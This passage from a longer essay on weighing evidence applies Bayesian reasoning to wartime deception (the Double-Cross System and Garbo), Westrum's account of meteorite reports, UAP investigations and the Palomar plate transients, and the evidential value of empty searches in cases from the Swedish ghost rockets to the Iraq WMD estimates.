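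An opponent makes this problem worse. The rich households refuse for reasons of their own, so if the surveyor learns from tax records how refusal varies with wealth, she can correct her average, and the correction may still work next year. Someone who wanted to mislead her would find out about the correction and arrange for different households to refuse. He could also supply false answers in whatever form she trusted most. Keeley pointed out that even the best theory should not fit all the data, because some of the data are always wrong. A scientist can usually assume that the errors have nothing to do with what she believes or how she checks, but she cannot assume this when someone is trying to deceive her. This is the part of Murphy's argument that ordinary statistics does not already cover.

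Murphy's advice to trust the expensive part is bad, however, because what an investigator pays for a report doesn't show whether it is true. Between 1940 and 1945, German intelligence sent about £85,000 in cash to its agents in Britain, who were under British control. It is more useful to ask how hard it would have been for the other side to fake the report, as Jones in effect did with the circular about petrol coupons.

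### Why deceivers prefer existing beliefs

*Deception Maxims*, a 1980 study sponsored by the CIA, drew rules of thumb for deceivers from historical cases. The best known is Magruder's principle, which the study named after a Confederate general. It holds that deceivers will generally find it easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to change it.

Bayes' rule shows why it is easier to reinforce a target's belief than to reverse it. Suppose a commander thinks an invasion is three times as likely to come at one place as at another. A false report that favors the first place with a likelihood ratio of only 2 will raise his odds to 6 to 1. If he thinks the odds are 20 to 1 against the place the deceiver wants him to watch, it will take a ratio of 20 just to bring him to even odds, and evidence that strong is harder to forge. People also tend to interpret unclear evidence in line with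 what they expect, as Israeli analysts did in 1973, so a deception that fits the target's expectations may need less false evidence.

Historians can identify successful deceptions more easily than attempts the target never noticed. Rules drawn from the successes are therefore better evidence of how deceivers succeed than of how often they do.

In 1944 Hitler and most of his senior commanders expected the Allies to invade at the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to England. The Allies knew this from reading German signals. They intended to land in Normandy, so they set out to keep the Germans expecting an invasion at Calais.

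### The Double-Cross System

One of their tools was a group of German spies in Britain who were really working for the British. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the Twenty Committee, which approved what these agents told the Germans. The committee took its name from the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is the official report he wrote in 1945. In it he claims that for most of the war the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

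The agents spent years sending mostly true information, because Masterman believed that a lie works only after a long period of truthful reporting. They also lived as real spies would. If the Germans told an agent to look at factories in Wolverhampton, he went there or the British sent a substitute, and the agent reported what a nervous spy could have seen. Masterman knew from questioning German agents how easily an invented journey is exposed. An interrogator would ask about the ferry at a certain river, and the spy would describe it, though anyone who had made the journey would have said there was a bridge.

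The most important agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. According to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, he and his British case officer invented 27 sub-agents, each with a full life story.

By the spring of 1944 the Allies could not hide that they were preparing an invasion, or that it would come somewhere between the Cherbourg peninsula and Dunkirk. The British therefore tried to make the Germans expect it later and further east than planned. After the Normandy landings, the agents would say that this was only a first attack and that a heavier one on the Pas de Calais would follow. The story depended on the First United States Army Group, a largely imaginary force supposedly waiting in south-east England. The agents reported its units and their locations, radio operators sent signals for divisions that did not exist, and the Allies put out dummy landing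 craft. The Allies later captured a German map of British forces as of 15 May that included the imaginary units.

The plan was clever because the Normandy landing did not contradict it. To a German officer watching Allied troops come ashore on 6 June, a main attack and a diversion would have looked much the same, at least for the first few days, so his best evidence was barely diagnostic. On 9 June Garbo sent a long message claiming that the Allies had had 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the landing, when the real number was about 50. He pointed out that none of the army group in the south-east had taken part, and concluded that the main attack was still to come at Calais.

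The Germans could check some of this. When real divisions reached France, prisoners confirmed that the agents had described them correctly, which gave the Germans more confidence in the reports about divisions still in England. But the British had made sure that those details were true. An agent under British control would pass the check as easily as a loyal one, so passing it was no evidence of loyalty. Murphy's remark about the wrong 95 per cent does not fit this case very well, because most of the divisions Garbo counted were real, and the invented third led the Germans to the wrong conclusion about the rest.

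After Garbo's message, the Germans ordered one armoured division from north-west of Paris to the Somme and moved another from Turnhout to Ghent, both towards the Pas de Calais. An infantry division that had orders to move, presumably to Normandy, turned back. Masterman counted seven divisions that the Germans kept near Calais for a fortnight when they might have sent them to the battle. He reported that well into the summer the Germans still expected a second landing.

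This is the deceivers' own account, which Masterman finished before anyone had sorted through the German evidence. The agents were also only one part of the deception, and they encouraged a belief the Germans already held. Newspapers reported that General Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, put the number of divisions held back at fifteen, but he said they were also there to protect V-weapon launching sites. There is good evidence that the Germans believed the false reports, but it does not show how many divisions would have stayed near Calais without them.

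The Germans went on trusting some of the agents after events had proved them wrong. In May 1944 an agent called Bronx sent a telegram asking her bank in Lisbon for £50 for her dentist. In a code the Germans had given her, this meant that she expected a landing in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. No landing took place there. In March 1945 the Germans sent her a new list of sums, from £30 for a landing south of Sweden to £100 for a combined landing and parachute attack in northern Germany. Masterman thought the Germans stayed loyal partly because their intelligence officers recruited their own agents. The officers' reputations, and probably their incomes, depended on those agents, so they defended them against anyone who doubted them.

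### The limits of deception

Someone who thinks ordinary rules of evidence are enough can use the same case to argue that deceivers are limited by staff and time. A single parachutist who changed sides might need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards, a housekeeper and perhaps a driver. In early 1943 the British wanted to invent seven to ten divisions, but they had too few radio operators to produce convincing signals for them, so the plan had to wait until the following winter.

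False reports must also agree with one another and with everything else the target can see. The Twenty Committee had to make sure that, on important matters, its agents did not contradict each other, newspapers, aerial photographs or prisoners. The agents' reports also could not be too similar. *Deception Maxims* calls a related rule Jones's lemma, after R. V. Jones. The rule is that deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information, although a deceiver who controls several of them will be more convincing.

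Cowden, in *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II*, describes a case of this strain which shows that an inconsistency can expose a deceiver only if the other side is willing to take it seriously. In July 1944 American officers in Cherbourg took control of Juan Frutos, a German agent who was supposed to be reporting on the port. The committee that approved his messages would not let him mention much of what was in plain sight, including troop movements through the harbour. His messages grew longer as he made excuses. This should have warned his German handlers, but they praised him and sent more detailed questions.

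Other liars can also spoil a deception. A man the British called Ostro sold the Germans reports that he made up from rumours and guesswork and attributed to nonexistent agents in England. The Twenty Committee feared he would name Normandy by accident. It considered several schemes for getting rid of him, and none worked.

Keeley thought that large organisations could not keep an explosive secret for long, because somebody would always talk. The Double-Cross System counts against a strong version of this claim, since its secret held well enough through the war even though many people knew it by 1944. But it came close to failing in late 1943, when the Germans got back a group of internees from the Isle of Man who had been in secret contact with prisoners from another camp, including a double agent. Masterman thought it almost certain that an account of that agent's case had reached Germany,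 although he saw no serious consequences.

In *Second World War Deception*, Bacon studied six Allied operations and listed seven reasons for their success, including control of all the key channels and good intelligence about how the enemy was reacting. Masterman warned that such a combination of advantages would surely not recur. An investigator who suspects deception should therefore ask which channels the opponent could control and look for one he could not.

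The Germans had such a channel within reach. A German intelligence officer in Lisbon, whom the British called Artist, knew that one of the leading double agents was working for Britain, and he had begun to help the British too. Early in May 1944, other Germans tricked him into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. The British closed down that agent's case and waited to see whether Artist's interrogators would work out the rest. The interrogators had not done so when the invasion began.

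## Whether to believe reports that no one can reproduce

A report can be hard to check even when everyone is honest. A farmer who sees a stone fall from the sky cannot make another one fall, and a scientist who arrives a week later has only the farmer's word and perhaps the stone. Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, argued that scientists miss real phenomena because they misjudge how such reports reach them. His opponents think scientists should wait for a measurement or a physical trace, because most strange reports are mistakes and checking them all would leave little time for anything else.

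Westrum used "social intelligence" to mean the news of strange events that travels from the public to scientists. He had already studied reports of UFOs and sea serpents, which may not exist. In Westrum (1978), *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, he turned to meteorites to learn how scientists had treated a real anomaly.

### Stones from the sky

In 1759 John Pringle, a Fellow of the Royal Society in London and later its president, declared that meteors never fell to the ground. His reasons, which Westrum quotes, were that he had read every account he could find and thought none of them well vouched for, and that if meteors had really fallen, the evidence would long ago have left "no room to doubt". Yet the Society's journal had printed a report of a meteor striking the earth in Jamaica in about 1700.

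The French Academy of Sciences received three supposed thunderstones from independent sources in 1769, and its historian remarked on how alike they were. Three of its members, including the chemist Lavoisier, analysed one and concluded in 1772 that it had not fallen from the sky. The Academy accepted fireballs more readily, and had approved a report on one the year before. Westrum points out that scientists see fireballs too, because they are visible across thousands of square miles. A stone lands in one field, where usually only a few villagers see it fall.

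The doubters had good reasons. Naturalists had only recently worked out that many "thunderstones" were fossils, lumps of pyrite or prehistoric axe heads, as Marvin (2007) explains in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*. People also reported rains of blood, milk and wool. Aristotle and Newton had both taught that there were no small bodies in space beyond the Moon.

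Chladni spent three weeks in the library at Göttingen in 1793, reading accounts of 24 fireballs and 18 meteorite falls. Witnesses described thunderclaps from a clear sky, and black-crusted stones that smelled of sulphur and were too hot to touch. The descriptions were so similar from place to place and century to century that he thought the witnesses were telling the truth. R. V. Jones mistakenly believed that Chladni had talked to people who saw stones fall.

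One of his best cases came from Hraschina in Croatia. In 1751 seven witnesses from widely separated places swore that they had heard a huge explosion and seen a ball of fire split in two. Some had watched a mass of iron hit a ploughed field. The 71-pound iron went to the imperial collection in Vienna with their statements. Andreas Stütz, who helped run the collection, wrote in 1790 that the witnesses had no reason to agree on a falsehood and that something real probably lay behind their story. But he called a fall from heaven a fairy tale and suggested that lightning had turned iron oxide into metal. Stütz was in effect following Jones's rule about witnesses, but he was wrong because this time they were also right about what they had seen.

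Chladni's book of 1794 convinced few people by itself. Four well-publicised falls followed within four years. The English chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon then analysed several of the stones and masses of iron found on the ground. In 1802 they reported that the stones closely resembled one another and differed from the known rocks of the Earth's crust. Both the irons and the metal grains in the stones contained nickel. Marvin thinks this persuaded leading scientists in England, France and Germany.

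On 26 April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, about 70 miles from Paris. The minister of the interior asked for an investigation, though Westrum suspects he may only have wanted to quiet the public, who were singing in the streets about stones from the moon. Jean-Baptiste Biot, a young physicist who already believed in meteorites, carried it out. According to the Linda Hall Library, he interviewed dozens of townspeople and searched the area, including its factories, for anything that resembled the stones. He also mapped where the stones had landed. The American Museum of Natural History's *Ernst Chladni and Rocks from the Sky* describes the mapped area as an ellipse 10 kilometres by 4, with its long axis parallel to the fireball's path.

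Amusing Planet's *The L'Aigle Meteorite Shower And The Birth of Meteoritics* (2024) recounts Biot's argument that witnesses from such varied backgrounds could hardly have conspired. The map is even better evidence, because the stones lay along the path of the fireball that he had worked out from what people told him. An invented or imagined fireball would not explain why thousands of unusual stones lay in that pattern.

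### What Pringle assumed

Westrum thought that Pringle had made two mistakes about how news travels, not that he was being arrogant. The "fallacy of complete reporting" is to assume that if something had happened, people would have reported it. The "fallacy of centrality" is to assume that if people had reported it, one would have heard about it.

Ridicule makes complete reporting unlikely. In the 1750s an Italian nobleman told the scholar Domenico Tata that a stone had fallen in Calabria. Westrum reports that Tata could hardly keep from laughing, but he asked for the stone and a statement from the eyewitnesses, and was impressed when they arrived. His friends warned him that scholars would attack him or humour him, so he did not publish the account for 39 years, and Pringle never read it.

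The geologist G. A. DeLuc made the other mistake. He thought that people who reported falling stones had suffered an optical illusion involving stones already on the ground. He noted in support that no reports came from the Amazon, where a traveller could go for miles without seeing a stone. He did not know that someone had found a meteorite, an enormous mass of iron standing alone, near the coast of Brazil in 1784. Apparently nobody published the discovery until 1816.

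The two mistakes reinforced each other. Scientists laughed at the reports, so witnesses kept quiet, and scientists took the silence as further evidence that nothing had fallen. Westrum granted that Pringle's assumption was reasonable for ordinary events, which witnesses have no reason to hide.

### Injuries that doctors did not recognise

Westrum later used the term "hidden event" for something "widely experienced but seldom reported", as the International UFO Congress put it in *Ron Westrum*, an announcement for one of his lectures. His second example was the physical abuse of children, which he had already paired with meteorites in an article that Science Frontiers' *Blinded By The Night* (1985) summarises.

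In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey described six infants with unexplained broken limbs and bleeding around the brain. Doctors did not generally recognise that parents were causing such injuries until 1962, when the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and his colleagues described what they called the battered child syndrome.

Scientists had doubted the testimony about meteorites, whereas doctors who saw battered children had physical evidence on X-rays but lacked testimony. The babies could not speak, and the adults who brought them to hospital often had a reason to lie. A doctor who assumed he would have heard about abuse if it were widespread was relying on the abusers to tell him. Once doctors knew what to look for, they could also diagnose abuse that had not happened, and some in Britain later argued that courts had convicted innocent parents based on contested theories about how such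 injuries arise.

"Hidden event" is a useful name for these cases, but it doesn't help anyone find new ones. When few people report something, an investigator can't tell from the reports whether it is rare or whether it is common but witnesses keep quiet.

### The case for waiting for better evidence

Westrum took the opposing argument seriously and traced it to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume thought "the knavery and folly of men" were so common that he would sooner believe in an extraordinary combination of them than in a miracle, which he defined as a violation of the laws of nature.

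Bayes' rule partly supports Hume. Suppose a scientist puts the odds against stones falling from the sky at a million to one, and a sworn report is 100 times as likely if they fall as if they do not. The report reduces the odds only to 10,000 to 1. A ratio of 100 is generous, because people had sworn for centuries that thunderstones fell from the sky when the objects were axe heads. The physicist Patrin, who doubted Howard's results, said that thousands of witnesses of this kind had certified thousands of absurdities.

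The weakness is in the starting odds. Falling stones conflicted with a belief about empty space that scientists had mistaken for a law of nature. Westrum says that most of them saw no possible explanation until Biot and the astronomer Laplace suggested that volcanoes on the moon might have thrown the stones out. That theory was wrong, but it made the reports easier to believe because it gave the stones a possible source.

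Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was more concerned with the effort of investigating such reports. In Westrum's summary, Polanyi's 1967 essay argues that strange experimental results often come from errors that are hard to find, so scientists may do better to ignore the results than to try to disprove them. Westrum saw that this would apply even more strongly to stories from the public, which come with no controls.

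Some invented figures show how much the work of finding genuine reports depends on the available tests. If one strange report in 1,000 is genuine and each takes a month to investigate, scientists will work for about 83 years for every genuine one they find. If a test that takes a day can first weed out 95 per cent of the false reports, the time falls to about seven years. Chemical analysis was such a test for meteorites. Westrum says it let scientists separate true meteorites from false ones without depending entirely on whoever had brought them in. Jones used liquid oxygen in the same way to sort reports about the V-2, and he later wanted wreckage before he would believe in flying saucers.

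In September 2023 a NASA panel on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the official replacement for "UFO") also put measurement first. It complained that sightings rarely came with data from calibrated instruments, several measurements of the same object or a record of how the sensor was working. Missing sensor data still limit what investigators can determine, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. UAP Research Faces Data Gaps as Department of War Releases Records* (2026). But the panel did not dismiss witnesses. It recommended a central reporting system as well as systematic searches with several kinds of sensor, according to Villarroel and Krisciunas's *A Civilian Astronomer's Guide to UAP Research* (2024).

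Kevin Krisciunas, an astronomer and co-author, had spent at least 1,029 nights observing under the open sky and had seen something anomalous on four of them. In 1969 he saw a glowing, slowly growing cloud with a blinking light in the middle. Three months later a magazine explained that the Apollo 12 astronauts had dumped water on their way to the moon. In 1994, from a mountain in Hawaii, he saw a red, flickering object low in the east. He marked its position on a star atlas, looked it up in an almanac and found that it was Venus. Without the time and position of each sighting, both might have remained unexplained.

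### What the Pentagon's office has counted

The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates UFO reports for the American government. NewsNation's *Annual UFO report attributes most cases to common objects* says that the office received 757 reports for the year to June 2024 and archived 444 because they lacked enough data to analyse. AARO's *Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2024) says that it had resolved 292 cases by publication, all as ordinary objects such as balloons, birds, drones, satellites and aircraft.

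AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, published in July 2026, covers another 319 reports. The office resolved 114 of them, archived 191 for lack of data and selected nine for further analysis. It also resolved 256 older cases. All 370 resolved cases had ordinary causes, including a man with a jet pack. Some reports from near security sites described objects that seemed to outperform any known technology, but none of these reports included technical data.

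The fact that every resolved case was ordinary is weak evidence against the existence of anything new, because the office resolves a case by matching it to something known. Anything truly new would stay among the unresolved cases. The quality of the data is a better guide. If the strange cases are mistakes, they should become rarer as the recordings improve, whereas a real unknown object should look stranger in a good recording than in a poor one. The annual counts do not sort cases by recording quality, but they do show that the office could not judge 60 per cent of the new reports. Similarly, by January 2024 the French agency GEIPAN had classed 3.3 per cent of its 3,037 cases as truly unexplained, while another 32.4 per cent remained unidentified mainly because data were missing.

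The Pentagon began publishing its UAP files in May 2026. *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon's UAP office had found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial technology, and stressed that "unresolved" means unknown. *Pentagon UAP files part 8* (Anderson, 2026) describes the batch of 20 November, which includes videos from the Middle East. *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (David, 2026) shows a slide from the same batch with the office's preliminary analysis of a 2023 radar event over the western United States that remains unresolved.

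Scientists have also set up their own instruments. The Galileo Project at Harvard ran eight infrared cameras for five months and reconstructed about 500,000 tracks. Its software flagged roughly 80,000 as unusual, and 144 remained ambiguous after people checked them. The team thought these were probably ordinary objects too, but could not confirm this without knowing their distance. None of this work addresses Vallée's suspicion that some people may be staging sightings.

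### Flashes on old photographic plates

An instrument can also produce a report that nobody can reproduce. From 1949, astronomers at Palomar Observatory in California photographed the sky on about 2,000 glass plates. A project led by the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel searched digital scans of the plates for star-like points that appear only once. Nine appeared together on a plate from 12 April 1950, seven years before the first artificial satellite was launched. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that the nine points are missing from a plate taken half an hour earlier in blue light and from another taken six days later in red.

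Villarroel's group believes that many such points are glints of sunlight from unknown objects orbiting the Earth. An object in the Earth's shadow cannot glint. *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* (Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of about 107,000 points, some 30 per cent fewer than expected lie where the shadow would fall at an altitude of 42,000 kilometres. The group calculates the shortfall at 7.6 standard deviations, far more than chance would produce. It accepts that up to two thirds of the points may be flaws in the plates or other false detections.

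Watters, Dominé and colleagues disagree in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* (2026), although three of the six belong to an organisation that studies UAP. They examined two published sets of points closely related to the one Villarroel's group used. There were more points towards the edges and corners of the plates, and some strips running north to south were empty. After allowing for this unevenness, they found no significant shortage of points in the shadow. They also object that nobody has shown any single point to be a real flash.

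Replying to an earlier version of the critique, Villarroel's group correctly argued that a study can tolerate false detections. An epidemiologist can compare two towns even if doctors get a tenth of the diagnoses wrong, provided they make the same mistakes equally often in both. The group also pointed out that its critics had looked for the shortage in only 4,866 points. An effect of 7.6 standard deviations in 107,875 points would shrink to about 1.6 in a sample that small, which is too weak to detect. But in their final version, the critics also tested the largest published set and again found no significant shortage.

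The argument therefore depends on whether flaws are equally common inside and outside the Earth's shadow. Villarroel's group says that plate flaws are unrelated to the shadow's position. But the telescope's schedule determined which plates covered the shadow, and if those plates had fewer flaws, the shadow would contain fewer points even if none of the points were glints. The group compared its points with the area of sky that the plates covered, which does not correct for some plates having more flaws than others.

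The schedule also affects a second claim, that the points are more common around the dates of nuclear tests. *Geomagnetic storm suppression of photographic plate transient detections in the POSS-I archive* (2026) gives the original result, which covered 2,718 days and would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. It also says that another researcher found the same link after allowing for cloud, rain and moonlight. Watters and colleagues reply that a day on which the telescope took no pictures cannot produce points. If the telescope worked on 60 per cent of the days around tests and 40 per cent of other days, points would appear more often around tests even if the tests had no effect. When they counted only the relevant observing days, the link was no longer significant.

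Inspecting the original 1950 plate under magnification has not settled the matter. Yang and Villarroel (2026), in *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates*, report that all nine points were on the plate, so the scanner had not created them. The points had sharper edges than the stars, and the person who examined them thought they were probably defects in the emulsion, the light-sensitive coating. Yang and Villarroel answer that a flash lasting a second or less would also look sharp, but they concede that magnification cannot distinguish such a flash from a defect. The sharp edges therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two explanations.

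A more promising test is to look for coma, the comet-shaped smear that a telescope's lenses and mirrors can give a star near the edge of the picture. A speck in the emulsion should not show coma, because no light passed through the telescope to make it. Busko (2026) reports in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates* that the brief points do show it. This is good evidence that light made some of them, though Busko says that it does not establish where the light came from. Yang and Villarroel also describe coma in points on plates from a German telescope, which supports the Palomar claims only indirectly.

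Watters and colleagues recount a similar case in astronomy. From the 1970s, researchers searched old photographic plates for visible flashes from gamma-ray bursts, which satellites had already shown to be real. After twenty years of searching collections that held about 910,000 plates, they had ten candidates that they could neither prove nor rule out. In 1996 a new satellite began to locate bursts quickly enough for astronomers to point telescopes at them, and they saw the first visible afterglow the next year. Yang and Villarroel want a comparable change of method and propose photographing the same patch of sky from two stations hundreds of kilometres apart. A real flash near the Earth would appear in both pictures, slightly shifted against the stars, and the shift would give its distance.

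### What the meteorites prove

The meteorite controversy shows that capable scientists can reject true reports for decades, and that their disbelief can help suppress the reports that would have changed their minds. It cannot show how often this happens, because Westrum chose meteorites knowing that the witnesses had been right.

A fair estimate would start with everything that villagers reported and scientists rejected in, say, 1790, which includes falling stones but also rains of milk and flesh, and "thunderstones", axe heads said to fall with lightning. Scientists were right to reject most of these reports, but hardly anyone writes about the correct rejections. Westrum himself called it "an open question" how far the meteorite case applies to other anomalies, and thought that the false thunderstones showed the dangers of relying on public reports.

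Meteorites also left stones behind, whereas Westrum acknowledged that most evidence for UFOs depends on the word of whoever saw them or took the photograph. Even by his account, scientists accepted meteorites only when they could check them for themselves, so the case gives little support for accepting testimony alone. It better supports keeping reports and objects that nobody can yet explain. The Hraschina iron stayed in Vienna for half a century, with sworn statements that its keepers did not believe, and was still there when chemists learned what to look for. Similarly, AARO said in its 2025 report that a new method of modelling sunlight on satellites had let it explain 238 sightings, more than half of them from earlier years.

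## When missing evidence counts against a hidden thing

John Pringle was wrong about meteorites, but his argument would have been good if everyone who saw a stone fall had reported it. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is first known in print from 1895, when British geologists were arguing about boulders that did not match the surrounding rock. Most thought that glaciers had carried the boulders there. Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors, and asked where the glaciers had left their moraine, the bank of debris that forms at a glacier's front. Thomas Sheppard replied with the saying, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

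Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders as it melted. Bell replied that such a sea would have left traces in countless places, and that hardly any had been found. The two arguments are compatible, because a single moraine is much easier to miss than the traces of a sea that covered the whole country.

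Bayes' rule shows how much an empty search should count. Let *d* be the probability that the investigators would have found a trace if the thing existed. They then had a probability of 1 − *d* of finding nothing. If the thing does not exist, and nobody fakes a trace, they were certain to find nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − *d*, and:

odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − *d*)

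If a search had a 90 per cent chance of finding a thing that exists, its failure divides the odds that the thing exists by ten. If the chance was 10 per cent, failure reduces those odds by only a tenth. The philosopher Elliott Sober concludes that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false, but nearly true when the search had little chance of success. In such cases, he writes, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". His main example is fossils. Few animals leave any, so a missing intermediate form is only slight evidence that two species had no common ancestor. Palaeontologists had found no coelacanth fossils from after the age of the dinosaurs and thought the fish was extinct, until a live one was caught off South Africa in 1938.

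The hard part is estimating *d*. One way is to see whether the same kind of search succeeds where the thing is known to exist. Geologists disagree about when the plates of the Earth's crust began to move, partly because certain rocks that seem to form only when plates move are missing from the distant past. Robert Stern argues that erosion cannot explain a gap in the evidence between about 1.6 and 1 billion years ago, because other signs of moving plates survive from before and after it. He concludes that the plates were nearly still during that period. His critics can answer that something peculiar to the period may have destroyed the evidence.

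### No wreckage in Sweden

In 1946 people in Sweden began to report strange objects in the sky, and the Swedish General Staff asked everyone to keep watch, which brought in many more reports. Jones was then Director of Intelligence on the British Air Staff. Some of his technical officers accepted the Swedish explanation that the Soviet Union was sending long-range flying bombs over Sweden.

Some of the objects were geese, and other sightings were probably of two meteors bright enough to see in daylight. An intelligence officer arranged the reports of one meteor by time and joined them into a track, on which the object sometimes hovered and sometimes flew hundreds of miles in half a minute. He had overlooked that nearly every witness saw it to the east, which would have been impossible if it had followed his track. The meteor had passed over the Gulf of Finland, and the reported times differed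 because the witnesses' watches were not set to the same time.

Jones did not believe the reports of Soviet flying bombs over Sweden, because nobody had found any wreckage. He said he would believe in them when somebody brought him a piece of one. About 10 per cent of German flying bombs had come down early through engine failure. The Soviet ones were supposedly flying twice as far, and he doubted that they could be much more reliable. Given the number of sightings, at least ten should already have crashed in Sweden.

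Ten crashes at that failure rate imply about 100 flights. If each missile had a 90 per cent chance of staying up, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 stayed up is 0.9 to the power 100, or about 1 in 38,000. An officer who had thought the missiles ten times as likely to exist as not should then have put the odds at about 3,800 to 1 against their existence.

That figure gives too much confidence because it is calculated as if the failure rate were known. Suppose Jones had allowed a 1 in 10 chance that Soviet engineers had cut failures to 1 per cent. At that rate, there would be a 37 per cent chance that 100 flights left no wreck. The overall chance of finding no wreck would then rise to about 1 in 27, nearly all of it from the possibility of the lower failure rate.

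The number of flights also matters, and it could be much smaller than the number of sightings, because a hundred people can report the same meteor. If only 20 missiles had flown, there would have been about a 12 per cent chance that none crashed, even at the German failure rate. A wreck might also have sunk in a lake. Jones's argument is therefore much stronger against a campaign large enough to explain the sightings than against a handful of flights. But a handful would have left most of the sightings unexplained, and the sightings were the only reason to believe in the missiles.

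Someone eventually handed in some lumps of material that had supposedly fallen from a missile. Government chemists at Farnborough analysed them and could not identify 98 per cent of one lump, because they had not tested for carbon. An air commodore who was inclined to believe in the missiles told Jones that the lump contained an unknown element. Jones and his colleague Charles Frank had already looked at it and seen that it was obviously coke.

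### A version that leaves no trace

Jones later used the same argument against flying saucers. People had reported so many that one should have broken down and left something behind. He accepted that a believer could say saucers never break down, but this adds another unlikely claim and so makes the theory less likely. He illustrated the point with a story about an eccentric Oxford colleague, who asked a student to suppose there was a tiger outside his door that was so frightened of him that it ran round the corner whenever he went to look.

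Almost any claim about a hidden thing can be reworked like this. Suppose an intelligence service has heard rumours of secret weapons plants at 1,000 sites, and 200 of the sites really have one. Of these plants, 180 are ordinary ones that a thorough search would always find, and 20 are so well hidden that no search would find them. The service searches one of the 1,000 sites thoroughly and finds nothing.

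The site cannot be one of the 180, so it must be one of the 20 perfectly hidden plants or one of the 800 sites with no plant. The probability that a plant exists there has fallen from 20 per cent to 20 in 820, or about 2.4 per cent, while the probability of a perfectly hidden plant has risen from 2 per cent to the same 2.4 per cent.

Keeley's claim that missing evidence can support a theory of concealment is therefore true only in a very limited sense. The probability of a perfectly hidden plant rose by less than half a percentage point, and only because the search ruled out the ordinary kind. The probability that there is no plant rose in the same proportion, from 80 per cent to 97.6 per cent, so it is still 40 times as high as the probability of a perfectly hidden plant. The probability that there is a plant of any kind, which is what a government would care about, fell by nearly nine tenths.

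Before the search, a real plant had a 1 in 10 chance of being perfectly hidden. After the search finds nothing, anyone who still believes in the plant has to believe that it is perfectly hidden. They may mistake this new certainty about how it is hidden for evidence that it exists.

The result depends on how common perfect concealment is. If half of the real plants had been perfectly hidden, the empty search would have lowered the probability of a plant only to 11 per cent. An analyst has to estimate that share before the search, perhaps from how often earlier searches missed known plants. Someone who expected to find the plant, and decides only afterwards that it was probably well hidden, is choosing the figure to protect the conclusion.

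### When silence is surprising

A search that finds nothing can be evidence for a hidden thing if that result is more likely when the thing exists than when it doesn't. The best-known case involves the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything striking them, according to the Nuclear Museum. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build a bomb. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, by which time Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

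Flyorov knew what the journals would normally contain. Physicists had published many papers on fission since its discovery was announced in 1939, and they had no ordinary reason to lose interest. Suppose he thought the papers had a 5 per cent chance of vanishing if nobody was working on a bomb, and an 80 per cent chance if somebody was. Their disappearance would then be 16 times as likely if there was a bomb project, which is enough to turn odds of 4 to 1 against a project into 4 to 1 in favour. The tiger's owner has no such evidence, because anyone would expect a corridor to have no tiger in it.

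The silence Flyorov noticed had other possible explanations. Many physicists had left their laboratories for war work such as radar, which would have meant fewer papers on most subjects. American physicists had also begun to hold back papers on fission in 1940, before the United States had a full-scale bomb project, for fear of helping Germany. At that stage the gap in the journals showed that physicists thought a bomb might be possible, but not that anybody was building one. By 1942 the United States and Britain were both working on a bomb.

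The Americans had concealed their work without deceiving anyone about it. To avoid leaving a gap, they would have had to keep publishing harmless papers on fission under the usual names. The British did something like this with their double agents, who kept sending the Germans the sort of reports real spies would have sent.

### The silence from Iraq

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones, with up to 500 tons in stock. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, and no substantial stocks of chemical or biological weapons. President Bush appointed a commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. *Case Study*,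 the chapter on Iraq in the commission's report, gives an unusually clear account of how analysts can misuse missing evidence.

The agencies had already made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had had a large one and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. Their failure to detect it was in effect a test of *d* on a real programme, and showed that their value of *d* was low.

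For some years they drew a reasonable conclusion from this. A 1997 assessment said there was no firm evidence that Iraq had begun to rebuild. It added that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and that the agencies could not tell whether that period had started.

The commission found that by 2002 analysts had "shifted the burden of proof" and wanted evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Some even took contrary information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding them.

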